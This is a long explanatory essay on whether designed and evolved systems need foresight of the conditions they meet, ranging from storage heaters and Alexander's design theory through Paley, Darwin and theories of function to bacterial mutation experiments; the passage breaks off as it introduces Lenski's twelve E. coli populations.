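# Must designers foresee the conditions a system will meet?

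## What does it mean for a designer to foresee conditions?

In design theory, foresight is a maker's expectation of the conditions a thing will meet in use. A bridge, a clock or a computer program works under some conditions and fails under others, and its maker usually has to finish it before those conditions arrive. Architects, engineers, biologists and philosophers have asked how something made earlier can suit circumstances that come later. The oldest answer is that someone foresaw those circumstances. Competing explanations include trial and error, devices that correct their own mistakes, spare capacity and learning. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who builds a system in one place and uses it in another, which now includes engineers whose systems learn from data.

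### Two ways to heat a house

An older electric storage heater warms a core of heavy clay blocks overnight on cheap electricity and releases the heat through the next day. The householder sets an input dial the evening before. The right setting depends on how cold the householder expects the next day to be, according to Energy Saving Trust's *Electric storage heaters*, a British advice page. Home Energy Scotland's *How to save energy when you've got electric storage heaters* recommends checking the weather forecast. If the forecast is wrong, turning the dial has no effect until the next charging period.

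Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree that it is warmer inside than outside, and the family wants 20°C. If the forecast is 8°C, the house will need 200 × 12 = 2,400 watts, or 57.6 kilowatt-hours over 24 hours, and the householder charges the heaters with exactly that. If the day is 2°C instead, the house loses 3,600 watts and the heat runs out after 16 hours. Half the charge would be surplus on a 14°C day.

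A thermostat wired to a gas boiler switches it on when the room falls below the chosen temperature and off when the room rises above it, so nobody has to know the day's weather in advance. The same thermostat works on both the mild day, when the boiler averages 2,400 watts, and the cold one, when it averages 3,600.

The thermostat's designer did foresee some conditions. The designer assumed that the temperature would vary, since otherwise a heater with one fixed setting would have been enough. The designer also assumed that the boiler could cover the range. In this house, a 6,000-watt boiler can hold 20°C until the outside temperature drops to −10°C (6,000 ÷ 200 gives 30 degrees of difference). On a colder night, the thermostat leaves the boiler running while the room cools. Finally, the designer assumed that heat warms the room. The device depends on this completely, because the same switch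 wired to a cooling unit would keep cooling a chilly room for as long as the power lasted.

*Fit* is how well a system does what it is for, or survives, in the conditions it actually meets. *Foresight* is a representation of future conditions that shapes what someone builds. The representation can be mistaken. The householder who expected 8°C had foresight in this sense because that expectation shaped the charge, even though the house went cold. A lucky fit is not foresight, as when a wide front door happens to suit a wheelchair that nobody foresaw thirty years earlier.

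Foresight also comes at different levels, and much of the disagreement about whether designers need it comes from people having different levels in mind. A designer may foresee:

- particular conditions (it will be 2°C on Tuesday);
- their range or probabilities (winters in this town run from −10°C to 15°C, and a night below −5°C comes about one year in three);
- their structure (a house loses heat faster when it is colder outside, and a running boiler raises the room temperature);
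- only that they will change (the family or the fuel supply will be different in twenty years, nobody can say how, so the installer leaves space for another kind of heater).

These kinds of foresight have no strict order, because a person can have one without another. A physicist can know the heat-loss rule for a house without knowing anything about the town's winters, and a clerk with fifty years of temperature records can know the range without knowing any physics. The thermostat's designer used the range, the structure and the simple expectation that conditions would change, but did not need to predict the weather on any particular day.

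Modern storage heaters complicate the contrast a little. They have thermostats too, but a thermostat can only release heat that the core already holds, so the heater still has to be set overnight to store the right amount. Energy Saving Trust's *A guide to using electric storage heater controls* explains that an automatic charge control sets this amount from the temperatures inside and outside and the amount of heat the home needed the previous day. That is still a forecast, roughly that tomorrow will resemble today, but a rule makes it instead of a person. A forecast is needed because the decision about heat comes before the heat is used. For a boiler the decision comes minutes ahead, and for a clay core it comes a day ahead. The installer's choice of heater size has to serve for as long as the heater stays on the wall, because no setting of the dial will make up for a heater that is too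 small.

### Form, context and misfit

In *The Need for Rationality*, the introduction to *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), the architect Christopher Alexander defined design as inventing physical things that display new order in response to function. The book then distinguishes the *form*, which the designer controls, from the *context*, which is whatever else places demands on the form. Fit is the mutual acceptability of the two, so it is a property of the pair rather than of either one alone.

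The designer partly chooses where to draw the line between form and context. In Alexander's example of a kettle, a designer who decides that the real problem is how kettles are heated makes the stove the form and the kettle part of the context. A designer who thinks kettles are a poor way to heat water may end up redesigning the house. Each choice changes what the designer has to foresee, because the designer must accept the context as given.

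Alexander observes that people can list misfits much more easily than they can describe fit. A machinist who wants a perfectly level metal face inks a standard steel block, rubs the face against it, and grinds away the high spots where ink appears. The ink shows bad fit directly, and good fit is only the absence of marks. People match buttons the same way, rejecting one as too large and another as too dark until they reach one with no visible difference. A full list of what a matching button requires would never end. It would have to rule out an electric charge of a thousand coulombs, which nobody writes down because no such button turns up. Similarly, hardly anyone can say what makes a house fit, but almost anyone can point to a kitchen that is hard to clean or a roof that lets in the rain.

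He therefore advised designers to list the potential misfits, give each one a variable that is 1 if the misfit occurs and 0 if it does not, and look for a form that makes every variable 0. His worked example, a plan to reorganise an Indian village of six hundred people for present and future conditions, had 141 variables and about 1,400 interactions among them.

The possible misfits are also endless, so the designer has to choose among them. Alexander's rule was to take the ones that seem most likely to go wrong, which means making a forecast. A designer can safely ignore the electrically charged button only because they already know what buttons are like. Each omission from the list is also a claim about the future, and it is harder to check because nobody wrote it down.

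Philip Steadman, a critic of the method, similarly objects that a designer can't imagine a misfit without a reasonably clear idea of the form and its context, whereas Alexander wanted the form to emerge from the analysis with no preconceptions. The objection seems right about lists that designers draw up at a desk. It has much less force against misfits that people discover by living in the building, such as a leaking roof, because nobody has to imagine them. Alexander accepted that putting a prototype into its real context is the true test of fit, but he wanted a method on paper because he thought trial and error too slow and too expensive.

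Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, drew a similar line between an artifact's "inner" environment, its own substance and organisation, and the "outer" environment in which it operates. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter. A clock for finding longitude at sea has to keep time on a rolling ship. Simon added that success very often depends on only a few characteristics of the outer environment. The maker of a ship's clock has to know that ships pitch, and roughly how hard, but doesn't need to know about any particular wave. Simon listed several ways to get this independence from the surroundings: passive insulation, feedback (which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had studied in general terms) and prediction. He remarked that people make artificial things "not always or usually with full forethought".

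### Where the knowledge sits

A system can suit its conditions closely even if its designer could not have described them. Knowledge of those conditions may be in the designer, the process that produces the design, or the finished system.

The ship's clockmaker is a clear example of a designer who knows about the conditions the system will meet. So is the householder, who in effect designs the next day's heating each evening by setting the input dial. The manufacturer of the old heater supplied the dial and left the weather forecasting to the customer.

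Alexander's traditional builders are an example of knowledge held in the building process. The Mousgoum of northern Cameroon built hemispherical huts whose shape keeps out much of the sun's heat, and they didn't need a theory of heat transfer to do it. Vertical ribs on the outside stiffen the walls, guide rainwater down, and give the owner footholds for repairs. According to Alexander, such builders keep strictly to tradition but mend any fault as soon as it bothers them, so only one thing changes at a time.

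Alexander explained why this matters with an imaginary board of 100 lights, where a lit light stands for a misfit. Every second, a lit light has an even chance of going out, and a dark one has an even chance of coming back on if any light connected to it is lit. With no connections, the board goes dark in a few seconds. If every light connects to every other, all 100 have to go out at once, which would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 10²² years. If the lights form ten separate groups of ten, the board takes about 2¹⁰ seconds, roughly a quarter of an hour. On this model, correction can replace foresight only where fixing one fault leaves most of the others unaffected, and where faults are fixed faster than conditions change. The anthropology is weaker than the model, because Alexander admitted that he had exaggerated the contrast between traditional and modern building, so the huts illustrate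 the argument rather than prove it.

The automatic charge control measures the temperature itself, so the knowledge is in the finished system. In *Puzzles of Fit*, the first chapter of a 1995 book on how fit arises, Gary Cziko describes a spider's venom as a kind of built-in knowledge of its prey. He distinguishes *adapted* complexity, fit already achieved, from *adaptive* complexity, the ability to achieve new fit. The venom is adapted, while the mammalian immune system is both adapted and adaptive. It can produce antibodies, proteins that bind to foreign substances, against artificial chemicals that none of the animal's ancestors ever met.

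Cziko's *Without Miracles* groups explanations of how knowledge gets into a process or system under providence, instruction and selection. Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* recounts how researchers used each in turn in the study of antibodies.

Providence means that the knowledge was there beforehand. Cziko points out in *The Fit of Biological Structures* that the word comes from a Latin verb that can mean "to foresee". The classic argument for providence is William Paley's, that living things, like a watch, must have had a maker. Paul Ehrlich's theory of immunity was a version that didn't need God. It implied that an animal's genes already held the plans for every antibody it could make. But animals can also make antibodies against artificial chemicals, which cast doubt on the theory because it was hard to see how the genes could hold plans for something so new.

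Instruction means that the conditions shape the thing directly. Under the template theory, an invading substance acted as a mould for the antibody that would fit it. Immunologists held this view for about twenty years, until they found things it could not explain, such as the fact that later antibodies usually bind better than earlier ones.

In selection, variants arise first, and the conditions then determine which ones persist. In Niels Jerne's theory, the body produces a large, random variety of antibodies, and those that bind best to the invader go through further rounds of variation and selection. Nothing in the body represents the invader in advance. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whom Cziko quotes, called this kind of process "hindsighted selection" and thought that human innovation worked the same way.

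Cziko is an advocate of the view that selection accounts for all growth of knowledge. He calls this a bold conjecture and concedes that most psychologists and philosophers have not adopted it. His labels also depend on the period considered. A genome with a ready-made plan for every antibody would look like providence within one animal's life, but selection among that animal's ancestors could have produced the plan. Similarly, an engineer who chooses the right boiler for a house is using foresight, but much of that foresight may come from experience with earlier houses that were poorly heated.

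### The strong thesis and its weaker rivals

The strong thesis says that a system fits its conditions only if someone foresaw those particular conditions. The storage heater makes this plausible, since misjudging the day's weather leaves the house cold. The thermostat looks like a counterexample, but a defender can always describe the conditions more loosely and say that the designer foresaw winter. That defence makes the thesis meaningless, so a particular condition has to be specific enough that a different one would have called for a different design.

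On weaker theses, the designer needs to foresee less. One is that the designer only has to know the range of conditions, or their probabilities, which is hard to defend where conditions fall outside any range that people could have listed. Another is that the designer has to know what affects what, but not the values. This thesis is weak where the relations themselves change. A still weaker thesis is that the designer only has to expect change, as long as there is some means of correction or some room to alter the design later. But someone has to survive an error to correct it, so this thesis has difficulty with any first error from which nobody recovers.

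The most extreme view is that no designer has to foresee anything, because selection can fit systems to their conditions afterwards. Doubts about this view concern how many failures selection requires, and whether a system that succeeded in past conditions is prepared for new ones. A separate proposal is to have the finished system learn about its conditions when it meets them. Its defenders still have to say what the designer must assume in advance for the system to learn the right thing.

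## Does preparation for future needs prove a planning mind?

The best-known defence of the strong thesis comes from theology. In *Natural Theology*, the English clergyman William Paley (1802) supported his comparison of living things to a watch by pointing to organs that form long before the animal can use them, which he called "prospective contrivances". He wrote that preparing something well ahead of its use "implies a contemplation of the future, which belongs only to intelligence". If that is right, anything that suits a condition it has not yet met proves that someone foresaw the condition.

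### Teeth in the gums

Human teeth were his first example. They form inside the gums and then stop growing, although the lips, tongue and palate are already complete. Teeth at birth would get in the way of sucking. A second set lies beneath the first and comes through years later, when the jaw has done most of its growing and the first teeth no longer fill it. Parts seem to grow in the order they are needed, since the teeth of a beetle grub, which has to gnaw as soon as it leaves the egg, mature before anything else.

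Paley thought the eye was an even clearer case. He called it "an optical instrument made in a dungeon", complete before any light has reached it. Birth is a sudden change, so the eye can't be adapting gradually to conditions the unborn animal already experiences. He compared its formation to a young man making spectacles for his old age, who could not choose the right lens without knowing how sight fails. He likened the lungs of a foetus to bellows at the bottom of the sea. Until they fill with air, some blood bypasses them through a hole in the heart, the foramen ovale, which closes after birth.

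Paley also took examples from instinct. A butterfly does not eat cabbage, but she lays her eggs on it for caterpillars she will never see. Paley did not credit the butterfly with a plan. He was even willing to grant that a hen sits on her eggs only because the smooth shells feel pleasant against her. In that case, he replied, "the prospection, which must be somewhere" is in the Creator rather than the hen.

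His argument has five steps:

1. An organ or instinct is in place before the animal needs it.
2. It suits the later need closely.
3. Only something that represents a need beforehand can produce a thing that suits it closely.
4. Neither the young animal nor its parents represent the need.
5. So some other mind did.

A Darwinian can accept almost all of this, including the claim that embryos and butterflies plan nothing, but denies that preparing for a need requires a representation of it.

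### Needs that have come up before

An infant's ancestors all went from darkness into light at birth, and later from milk to solid food. Because these changes happened throughout its lineage, inheritance and selection can prepare the infant for them before it goes through them itself.

Suppose that children inherit the age at which their teeth come through. In this example, with invented figures, 60 out of every hundred survive if they have teeth at birth, 80 if the teeth come at six months, and 50 if they come at two years. If the three types start out equally common, and all survivors have the same number of children, the six-month type will account for 94 per cent of births after ten generations. The six-month timing spreads because children who have it survive more often and pass it on, and nothing in this process represents weaning.

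Paley anticipated the appeal to descent. He imagined finding a watch that could make other watches. The finder would admire it all the more, but would not suppose that the parent watch had designed its offspring, any more than the river that turns a mill designed the mill. This is a good answer to inheritance alone, because a line of identical watches leaves the arrangement of the parts unexplained, however far back it goes. Selection requires copies to differ slightly and those differences to affect how many further copies are made, and Paley's watches meet neither condition. He did consider the idea that nature had once produced every possible form and the unworkable ones had died out. He objected that nobody sees such experiments happening, and that unicorns and centaurs ought to exist. That is a fair objection to whole animals appearing at random, but it doesn't apply to the slight differences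 that breeders find in every litter.

A believer can accept natural selection and add that God foresaw what it would produce, because Paley treated forming the eye and fixing the "series of causes" that forms it as the same thing. This position is consistent, but it gives up most of the evidence for a planning mind. Teeth in the gums were supposed to reveal a mind because nothing else could have put them there, and a believer who accepts selection already has another explanation for them.

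Selection has prepared a lineage only for conditions its ancestors met. If biologists found an elaborate organ that had never been useful before but closely suited a condition none of the animal's ancestors had met, Paley's inference to a designer would be much harder to resist. A looser match could still be luck, as when a wide front door happens to suit a wheelchair.

One of Paley's own examples is more typical. A hen that has had no contact with a cock will still sit on her eggs, though they cannot hatch. Paley explained that the instinct is "calculated for a state of nature". We would expect the same from selection, since sitting on eggs helped the hen's wild ancestors reproduce. The example doesn't settle the matter, because a Creator might have chosen to fit birds only to the wild. But a defender of foresight then has to explain why that foresight did not extend to domestic hens.

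### Hume and Kant

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the argument from design before Paley wrote. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the character Cleanthes describes the world as one great machine made of endless smaller ones. Cleanthes argues that means fit ends in nature much as they do in human inventions, so the causes must be alike too.

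Another character, Philo, replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen builders at work, and nobody has seen a world being made. Paley answered that we would still infer a watchmaker if we had never seen anyone make a watch. He is probably right about the watch, but we already know a great deal about what people make from brass and glass. Our only comparable knowledge of what makes eyes comes from watching them grow in animals.

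Philo's remark about a ship is a stronger objection. Someone who admires a fine ship will think highly of its carpenter, then be surprised to find "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved through ages of trials and mistakes. Hume adds that many worlds might have been "botched and bungled" before this one. The objection applies to human artefacts as much as to animals, because the ship can suit the sea better than anything its carpenter could have worked out. It even applies to the spectacles, since the young man learned from older people that his sight would fail.

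Philo also asks how an animal could survive unless its parts suited one another. That requirement explains why we don't see hopelessly built animals, but not why eyes are so good, since animals can survive with poor ones. Hume described how improvements accumulate in shipbuilding, but he didn't work out an equivalent process for animals.

Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Judgment* (1790), held of organisms that we "cannot even think them as organized things" without also thinking that something produced them intentionally. He meant this as a claim about how human beings have to think when they study organisms, not as a proof that anyone had produced them intentionally. He called it a maxim of reflective judgment, meaning a rule for inquiry. He also rejected the comparison with a watch, because the parts of a living body produce and repair one another, unlike the wheels of a watch.

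Kant thought it absurd to hope that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had arranged. Darwin's theory is strong evidence against that, at least for how organisms suit their surroundings. Kant's rule of studying organisms by asking what their parts are for has lasted better. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland still begins with that question.

### Darwin's builder

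Francisco Ayala recounts in *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007) that Darwin read Paley as a student at Cambridge and enjoyed the book as much as he enjoyed Euclid. Ayala argues that Darwin's main achievement was explaining the design of organisms by natural causes, and that providing evidence for evolution may have been a secondary aim.

In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin asked readers to imagine an architect who has to build with uncut stones that have fallen from a cliff. The architect picks wedge-shaped stones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. Each stone has its shape for good physical reasons, such as the kind of rock and the slope of the cliff, but those reasons have no connection with the building. Darwin thought that the variations among living things were like the stones. They have causes, and the causes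 bear no relation to what selection later makes of them. (Biologists have since tested this by experiment.)

He used the image against critics who said that selection explains nothing until someone gives the cause of every variation. A person who knew nothing about building would learn a lot from hearing why the wedge-shaped stones went into the arches, even if nobody could say how each stone got its shape.

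The American botanist Asa Gray accepted natural selection but believed that variation had been guided along beneficial lines. Darwin asked whether God had made the crops and tail-feathers of pigeons vary so that fanciers could breed their grotesque pouters and fantails, or had made dogs vary so that men could breed savage ones for bull-baiting. If not, he saw no reason to think that God had guided the variations behind wild animals either. He conceded that an omniscient Creator must foresee every result of the laws of nature, and he left this difficulty unsolved, comparing it to the problem of free will and predestination.

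The weakness of the image is that an architect has a plan, while natural selection has nobody to decide that the building needs an arch. Darwin's account of what he called unconscious selection partly fixes this. A pigeon keeper who has too many birds and happens to like short beaks will tend to kill the long-beaked ones, and over time the whole flock will change, although the keeper never meant to create a breed. The first person to keep a pigeon with a slightly enlarged crop did not know that this was the first step towards the pouter. These keepers preferred some of their birds to others but did not foresee the result. In the wild there isn't even a preference, because selection happens through death and failure to breed.

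### Chickens, eggs and the first cell

The argument from foresight still has defenders. In 2019 the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, published *Foresight* by the Brazilian chemist Marcos Eberlin. In an extract from the book, *Which came first?*, Eberlin argues that nature is full of problems that were solved before they arose. A hen's egg contains all the food the chick will need, pores that let in air, and membranes that trap enough air for a first breath before hatching. Its shell is hard enough to protect the chick but weak enough for it to break.

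The reply to Paley covers cases like the chick, since every ancestor of the chick also had to get out of an egg. But Eberlin relies most on cases where two things depend on each other. Cells need membranes with protein channels, and only cells make those proteins. A cell needs proteins to copy its DNA, and it needs DNA to make the proteins. Many proteins need chaperones, which are themselves proteins, to help them fold properly. He says that in our experience only minds anticipate such problems, and that nobody has demonstrated an unguided process that does so with all the parts in place at the origin. He concludes that intelligent design is the only adequate explanation, though he allows that ordinary natural causes may have carried out some of the plan.

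This argument is better than Paley's in one respect, because it addresses needs that arise for the first time. No ancestors faced such a need, so selection could not have acted on how well they met it.

Biologists reply that parts that depend on each other now need not have done so from the beginning. A part that is only slightly useful at first can become indispensable once other parts adapt to it. A stone arch falls down if one stone is missing, yet masons build it one stone at a time over a wooden frame that they later remove. Fish and amphibians were laying eggs long before there were chickens, so birds inherited egg-laying and modified it. Christian Anfinsen showed that one small protein, ribonuclease, folds correctly without help, which suggests that early proteins could have folded without chaperones. In the early 1980s, Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman found that RNA, a chemical relative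 of DNA, can speed up reactions as well as carry genetic information. Many biologists therefore suspect that RNA once did both jobs, before DNA and proteins each took over one.

None of this amounts to a known route from simple chemicals to a cell, and nobody has made a cell from them in a laboratory. Natural selection can't fill the gap alone, because it works only on things that already reproduce. Eberlin is right to point this out. But the appeal to experience is much weaker here than it looks, since every mind we have observed anticipating a problem belonged to an animal made of cells, and we have no experience of minds that existed before cells did. I also doubt that there was a problem to anticipate, because a problem needs something that would be worse off without the solution, and before there was life, nothing was trying to become a living thing.

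### What a coin machine is for

Some of the dispute is about words. Paley insisted that there can't be design without a designer. If that is true by definition, nobody should agree that teeth are designed until someone has shown that they had a designer. Ayala uses "design" to mean only that the parts of an organism are organised to perform functions, so he can say that kidneys are designed to regulate the blood. Either usage is fine, but it is a mistake to agree that an eye is designed in Ayala's sense and then conclude that it had a designer because "design" implies one. Paley at least gave a separate argument for the connection, based on his claim about representing needs.

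"Purpose" is harder to separate from a mind, and philosophers have several theories of what it means for a thing to have a purpose. Daniel Dennett's essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) contains a useful test. A drinks machine accepts American quarters and rejects other coins. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas because they have the same size, weight and metal as quarters. Its makers never considered Panama. What is its coin detector for now?

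The simplest theory is that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. The detector was made to pick out American quarters, so on this theory it makes a mistake every time it accepts a Panamanian coin, even though the owner gets paid and the customer gets a drink. A defender can say that the new owner's intention also counts. That seems sensible, but it means that the relevant foresight may come years after the artefact leaves the factory. The theory also can't explain what hearts and kidneys are for unless they too had a maker.

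Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) gave one definition for both organs and artefacts. The function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping is a result of having them. If a drinks company put a machine in Panama because it takes balboas, taking balboas is its function. If a cargo ship's crew unloaded it there by accident, taking balboas is not its function, even if it does take them. The definition does not mention foresight. What a thing does can explain why it is there through either someone's plan or selection.

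Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample. A hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so under Wright's definition, its function is to release gas, which is absurd.

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids this by requiring a history of copying. In her theory, a thing has a *proper function* if it descends by copying from earlier things that did the same job, and their doing it helps explain why more of them exist. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. The factory kept making the detector because it worked with quarters, so the first machine in Panama is still for detecting quarters. If the factory then gets so many orders from Panama that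 they become its reason for continuing to make the design, later machines are for detecting balboas, even if they are identical to the first.

This theory has difficulty explaining the function of the first copy of anything, because it has no ancestors. Millikan answers that a new device can get its function from its maker's intention, and that the maker's capacity to form intentions has its own history of selection. Foresight can therefore give a new invention its function, but it is only one way for a thing to get a function.

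Dennett thinks there are reasons nobody has ever represented, which he calls free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will then get all the food, but the chick doesn't know this, and nothing else did until naturalists worked it out. Critics object that a reason has to be somebody's reason. The disagreement seems partly verbal, since Dennett means that cuckoos do this because those that did it in the past left more offspring. He takes a similar view of the machine in Panama. Once its owners have chosen it to detect balboas, it is a balboa detector, and there is no deeper fact about what it "really" detects.

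The choice of theory affects whether a system counts as fitting its conditions. The same machine, taking the same coins, fits well if its purpose is to detect balboas and badly if its purpose is to detect quarters. We can't say whether an unforeseen use is a success or a failure until we decide who or what determines the system's purpose.

In *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), Beth Preston questions whether makers have the kind of foresight that Paley took as his model. She criticises what she calls the centralised control model, in which a maker has a complete design in mind and then carries it out. She argues that people improvise much of what they make and do together. Someone making soup from leftovers may not know what kind of soup it is until it is nearly done. Users also keep changing what things are for, so the maker's plan is only one influence on the result. On her approach,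 the drinks company and its customers in Panama helped give the machine its function without altering its mechanism.

This seems right about soup, and about traditional builders like Alexander's, who mended each fault as it appeared. It is less convincing for things that are expensive to alter once made. The coin detector's designer had to decide which sizes and weights it would accept before the factory could produce it. That was a plan in the ordinary sense, though it didn't include using the detector in Panama.

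## How does selection produce fit without foresight, and what does it cost?

Darwin's reply to Paley depends on natural selection doing what Paley thought only a mind could do. As in the example of the teeth, selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that tend to inherit the differences, and differences that affect survival or breeding. The process repeats in each generation, starting from the population that the previous round altered. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that anything with variation, reproduction and inheritance may evolve, not only animals and plants.

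Repeated selection lets small advantages add up. Suppose one individual in a million carries a variant, and carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than their rivals. The ratio of carriers to the rest grows by 1 per cent a generation, so carriers make up half the population after ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. That takes about a month for bacteria that divide every half hour and about 35,000 years for people.

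Selection also makes unlikely combinations likely. If two mutations each occur once in 100 million births, both will occur in the same newborn about once in 10¹⁶ births. But if the first is useful alone and spreads through the population, the second only has to occur in one of the next 100 million births or so. This requires the first mutation to be useful alone, or at least harmless, because selection doesn't keep a variant for what it might later become.

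All this assumes that mutations are random, but only in the sense that, as with Darwin's fallen stones, a mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism needs it. Some kinds of change to DNA are still much more common than others. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how Deepa Agashe and colleagues altered this bias in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and changed the supply of helpful mutations. If organisms could produce the mutations they needed, that would be instruction in Cziko's sense, and selection would explain much less.

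### A virus and a slot machine

In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück tested this with *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. When Luria spread a culture on a plate covered with the virus, nearly all the bacteria died, but often a few survived and formed colonies, and their descendants were resistant too. Either contact with the virus had made those few resistant, or a mutation had already made them resistant while the culture was growing. Nobody could check beforehand, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

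Luria got the idea for an indirect test at a university dance, where he watched a colleague feed dimes into a slot machine, lose most of them, and then hit the jackpot. If exposure causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, independently of its relatives. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Separate cultures grown in the same way should therefore have fairly similar numbers of survivors.

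If mutations happen during growth, earlier ones leave more resistant descendants. A mutation at the last division leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves 1,024. Most cultures will therefore have few survivors or none, and an occasional one will have a very large number.

| What Luria counted | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
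| 10 samples from another single culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 100 separate cultures | 10.12 | 6,270 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Samples from a single culture differed no more than expected by chance, so the counting method did not cause the differences between cultures. Across separate cultures, the variance in the number of resistant bacteria was 60 to 620 times the mean. In the series of twenty cultures, eleven had no resistant bacteria and one had 107.

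The cultures without survivors also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. In the last series, 29 of the 87 cultures had no survivors. If mutations themselves follow a Poisson distribution, the proportion of cultures with no mutation is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. That makes m about 1.1, or one mutation for every 220 million bacteria added as the cultures grew.

The test rules out less than textbooks often claim. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the two largest series with modern statistics. They confirmed that exposure could not have caused all the resistance. But a model in which exposure caused some of it did about as well as one in which exposure caused none, even after they penalised the mixed model for its extra parameter. For one of the two series, neither model fitted well.

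Better evidence came in the 1950s, when Joshua and Esther Lederberg pressed velvet onto a plate of bacterial colonies and used it to stamp copies of the colonies onto other plates. They exposed only the copies to a lethal agent, saw which colonies survived, and went back to the survivors' unexposed siblings on the original plate. By repeating this, they bred resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the agent. So at least some mutations arise before they become useful.

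### Starving on lactose

Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, argued that nobody had properly looked for mutations that arise in response to the conditions bacteria face. The virus used in earlier experiments kills sensitive bacteria quickly, and resistance takes several generations to appear after the DNA changes, so a bacterium that mutated in response to the virus would have died before the mutation could help.

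The experimenters put a strain of *E. coli* with a defective gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria could not grow, but they did not die. About 20 colonies that could use lactose appeared within two days, and roughly eight more appeared each day after that. When the experimenters added the lactose one or three days late, the extra colonies were delayed by the same amount. Meanwhile, the number of bacteria resistant to valine, an amino acid that was not on the plates, did not rise. The bacteria seemed to be accumulating only useful mutations.

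A more striking case involved bacteria that had lost the lactose gene altogether. They have a dormant gene that can replace it, but only after two mutations, each rarer than one in 100 million, and neither helps on its own. Yet within about two weeks, some of their descendants could use lactose. Cairns and his co-authors suggested that cells "may have mechanisms for choosing which mutations will occur", perhaps by trying out variant copies of a gene and writing the successful one back into their DNA. They added that the issue was too important to settle with "three or four rather ambiguous experiments".

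That caution was wise. In one of their other experiments, bacteria had to lose a stretch of viral DNA before they could grow, and they apparently lost it only when the right sugars were present. But John Mittler and Richard Lenski reported in 1990 that starving bacteria lost it without the sugars too. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) mentions that many useless mutations also occur in the lactose system.

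Biologists have since proposed two main explanations, and *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* points out that in both, mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful. In the first, starvation switches on error-prone copying of DNA, which produces more mutations of every kind. In the second, the defective gene still works slightly, so cells that happen to have many copies of it can grow a little, and each extra copy is another place where a repair could happen by chance. *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* argues against the second explanation because some colonies contained only repaired cells when they were just two cells old. *Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* still treated how much each contributes as unsettled.

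Few biologists now think that starving bacteria selectively produce the mutations they need. They may well mutate faster, but that requires no information about which mutation would help. At most, they are responding to poor conditions, much like a designer who expects change without knowing what it will be.

The one real exception is CRISPR, a system that many bacteria use to copy a piece of an invading virus's DNA into their own and recognise the virus next time. Their descendants inherit the copy, so the change is heritable and matches a need. Holmes and colleagues give this as a reason to take mixed models seriously. But selection presumably built the copying system in lineages that viruses had attacked for a very long time, and the system records a virus only after the virus has invaded.

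### Do plants protect their important genes?

A later dispute concerned where mutations occur. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) collected new mutations in thale cress, a small flowering plant, using lines in which selection had had little chance to remove them. They reported 58 per cent fewer mutations within genes than in the DNA nearby, and 37 per cent fewer in essential genes than in others. To explain this, they proposed that repair proteins go to chemical marks on the DNA's packaging, and that these marks are common on active and essential genes.

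Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, argued that ordinary selection against harmful mutations could explain the supporting evidence from wild plants. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, questioned whether the reported mutations were real. Only 160 of the 4,322 passed a conventional filter. More than half of the rest lay close to long runs of the DNA letters A or T, where sequencing machines often misread a letter. Simulated errors of this kind produced almost the same dip in mutations around genes as Monroe's team had found. In the most reliable data, essential genes showed no significant protection from mutation.

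Monroe's team published a correction on the same day as this criticism. According to the 2023 review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, they maintain that their findings hold despite the errors. The headline figures now look unreliable. The general idea that repair favours genes has better support, because Eric Belfield and colleagues found in 2018 that one of thale cress's repair systems protects genes more than the DNA between them.

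Even if Monroe's figures had held up, they would not show that a plant anticipates its needs, because selection on past plants could have produced the bias. That bias would not make a mutation for drought resistance any more likely in a plant facing its first drought.

### Twelve flasks

If mutations don't anticipate needs, and selection keeps only what works now, it isn't obvious how a lineage acquires a trait that takes several steps to evolve. The best experimental case comes from Lenski's laboratory. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day his team moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations before the next transfer. The liquid contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally take in when oxygen is present.

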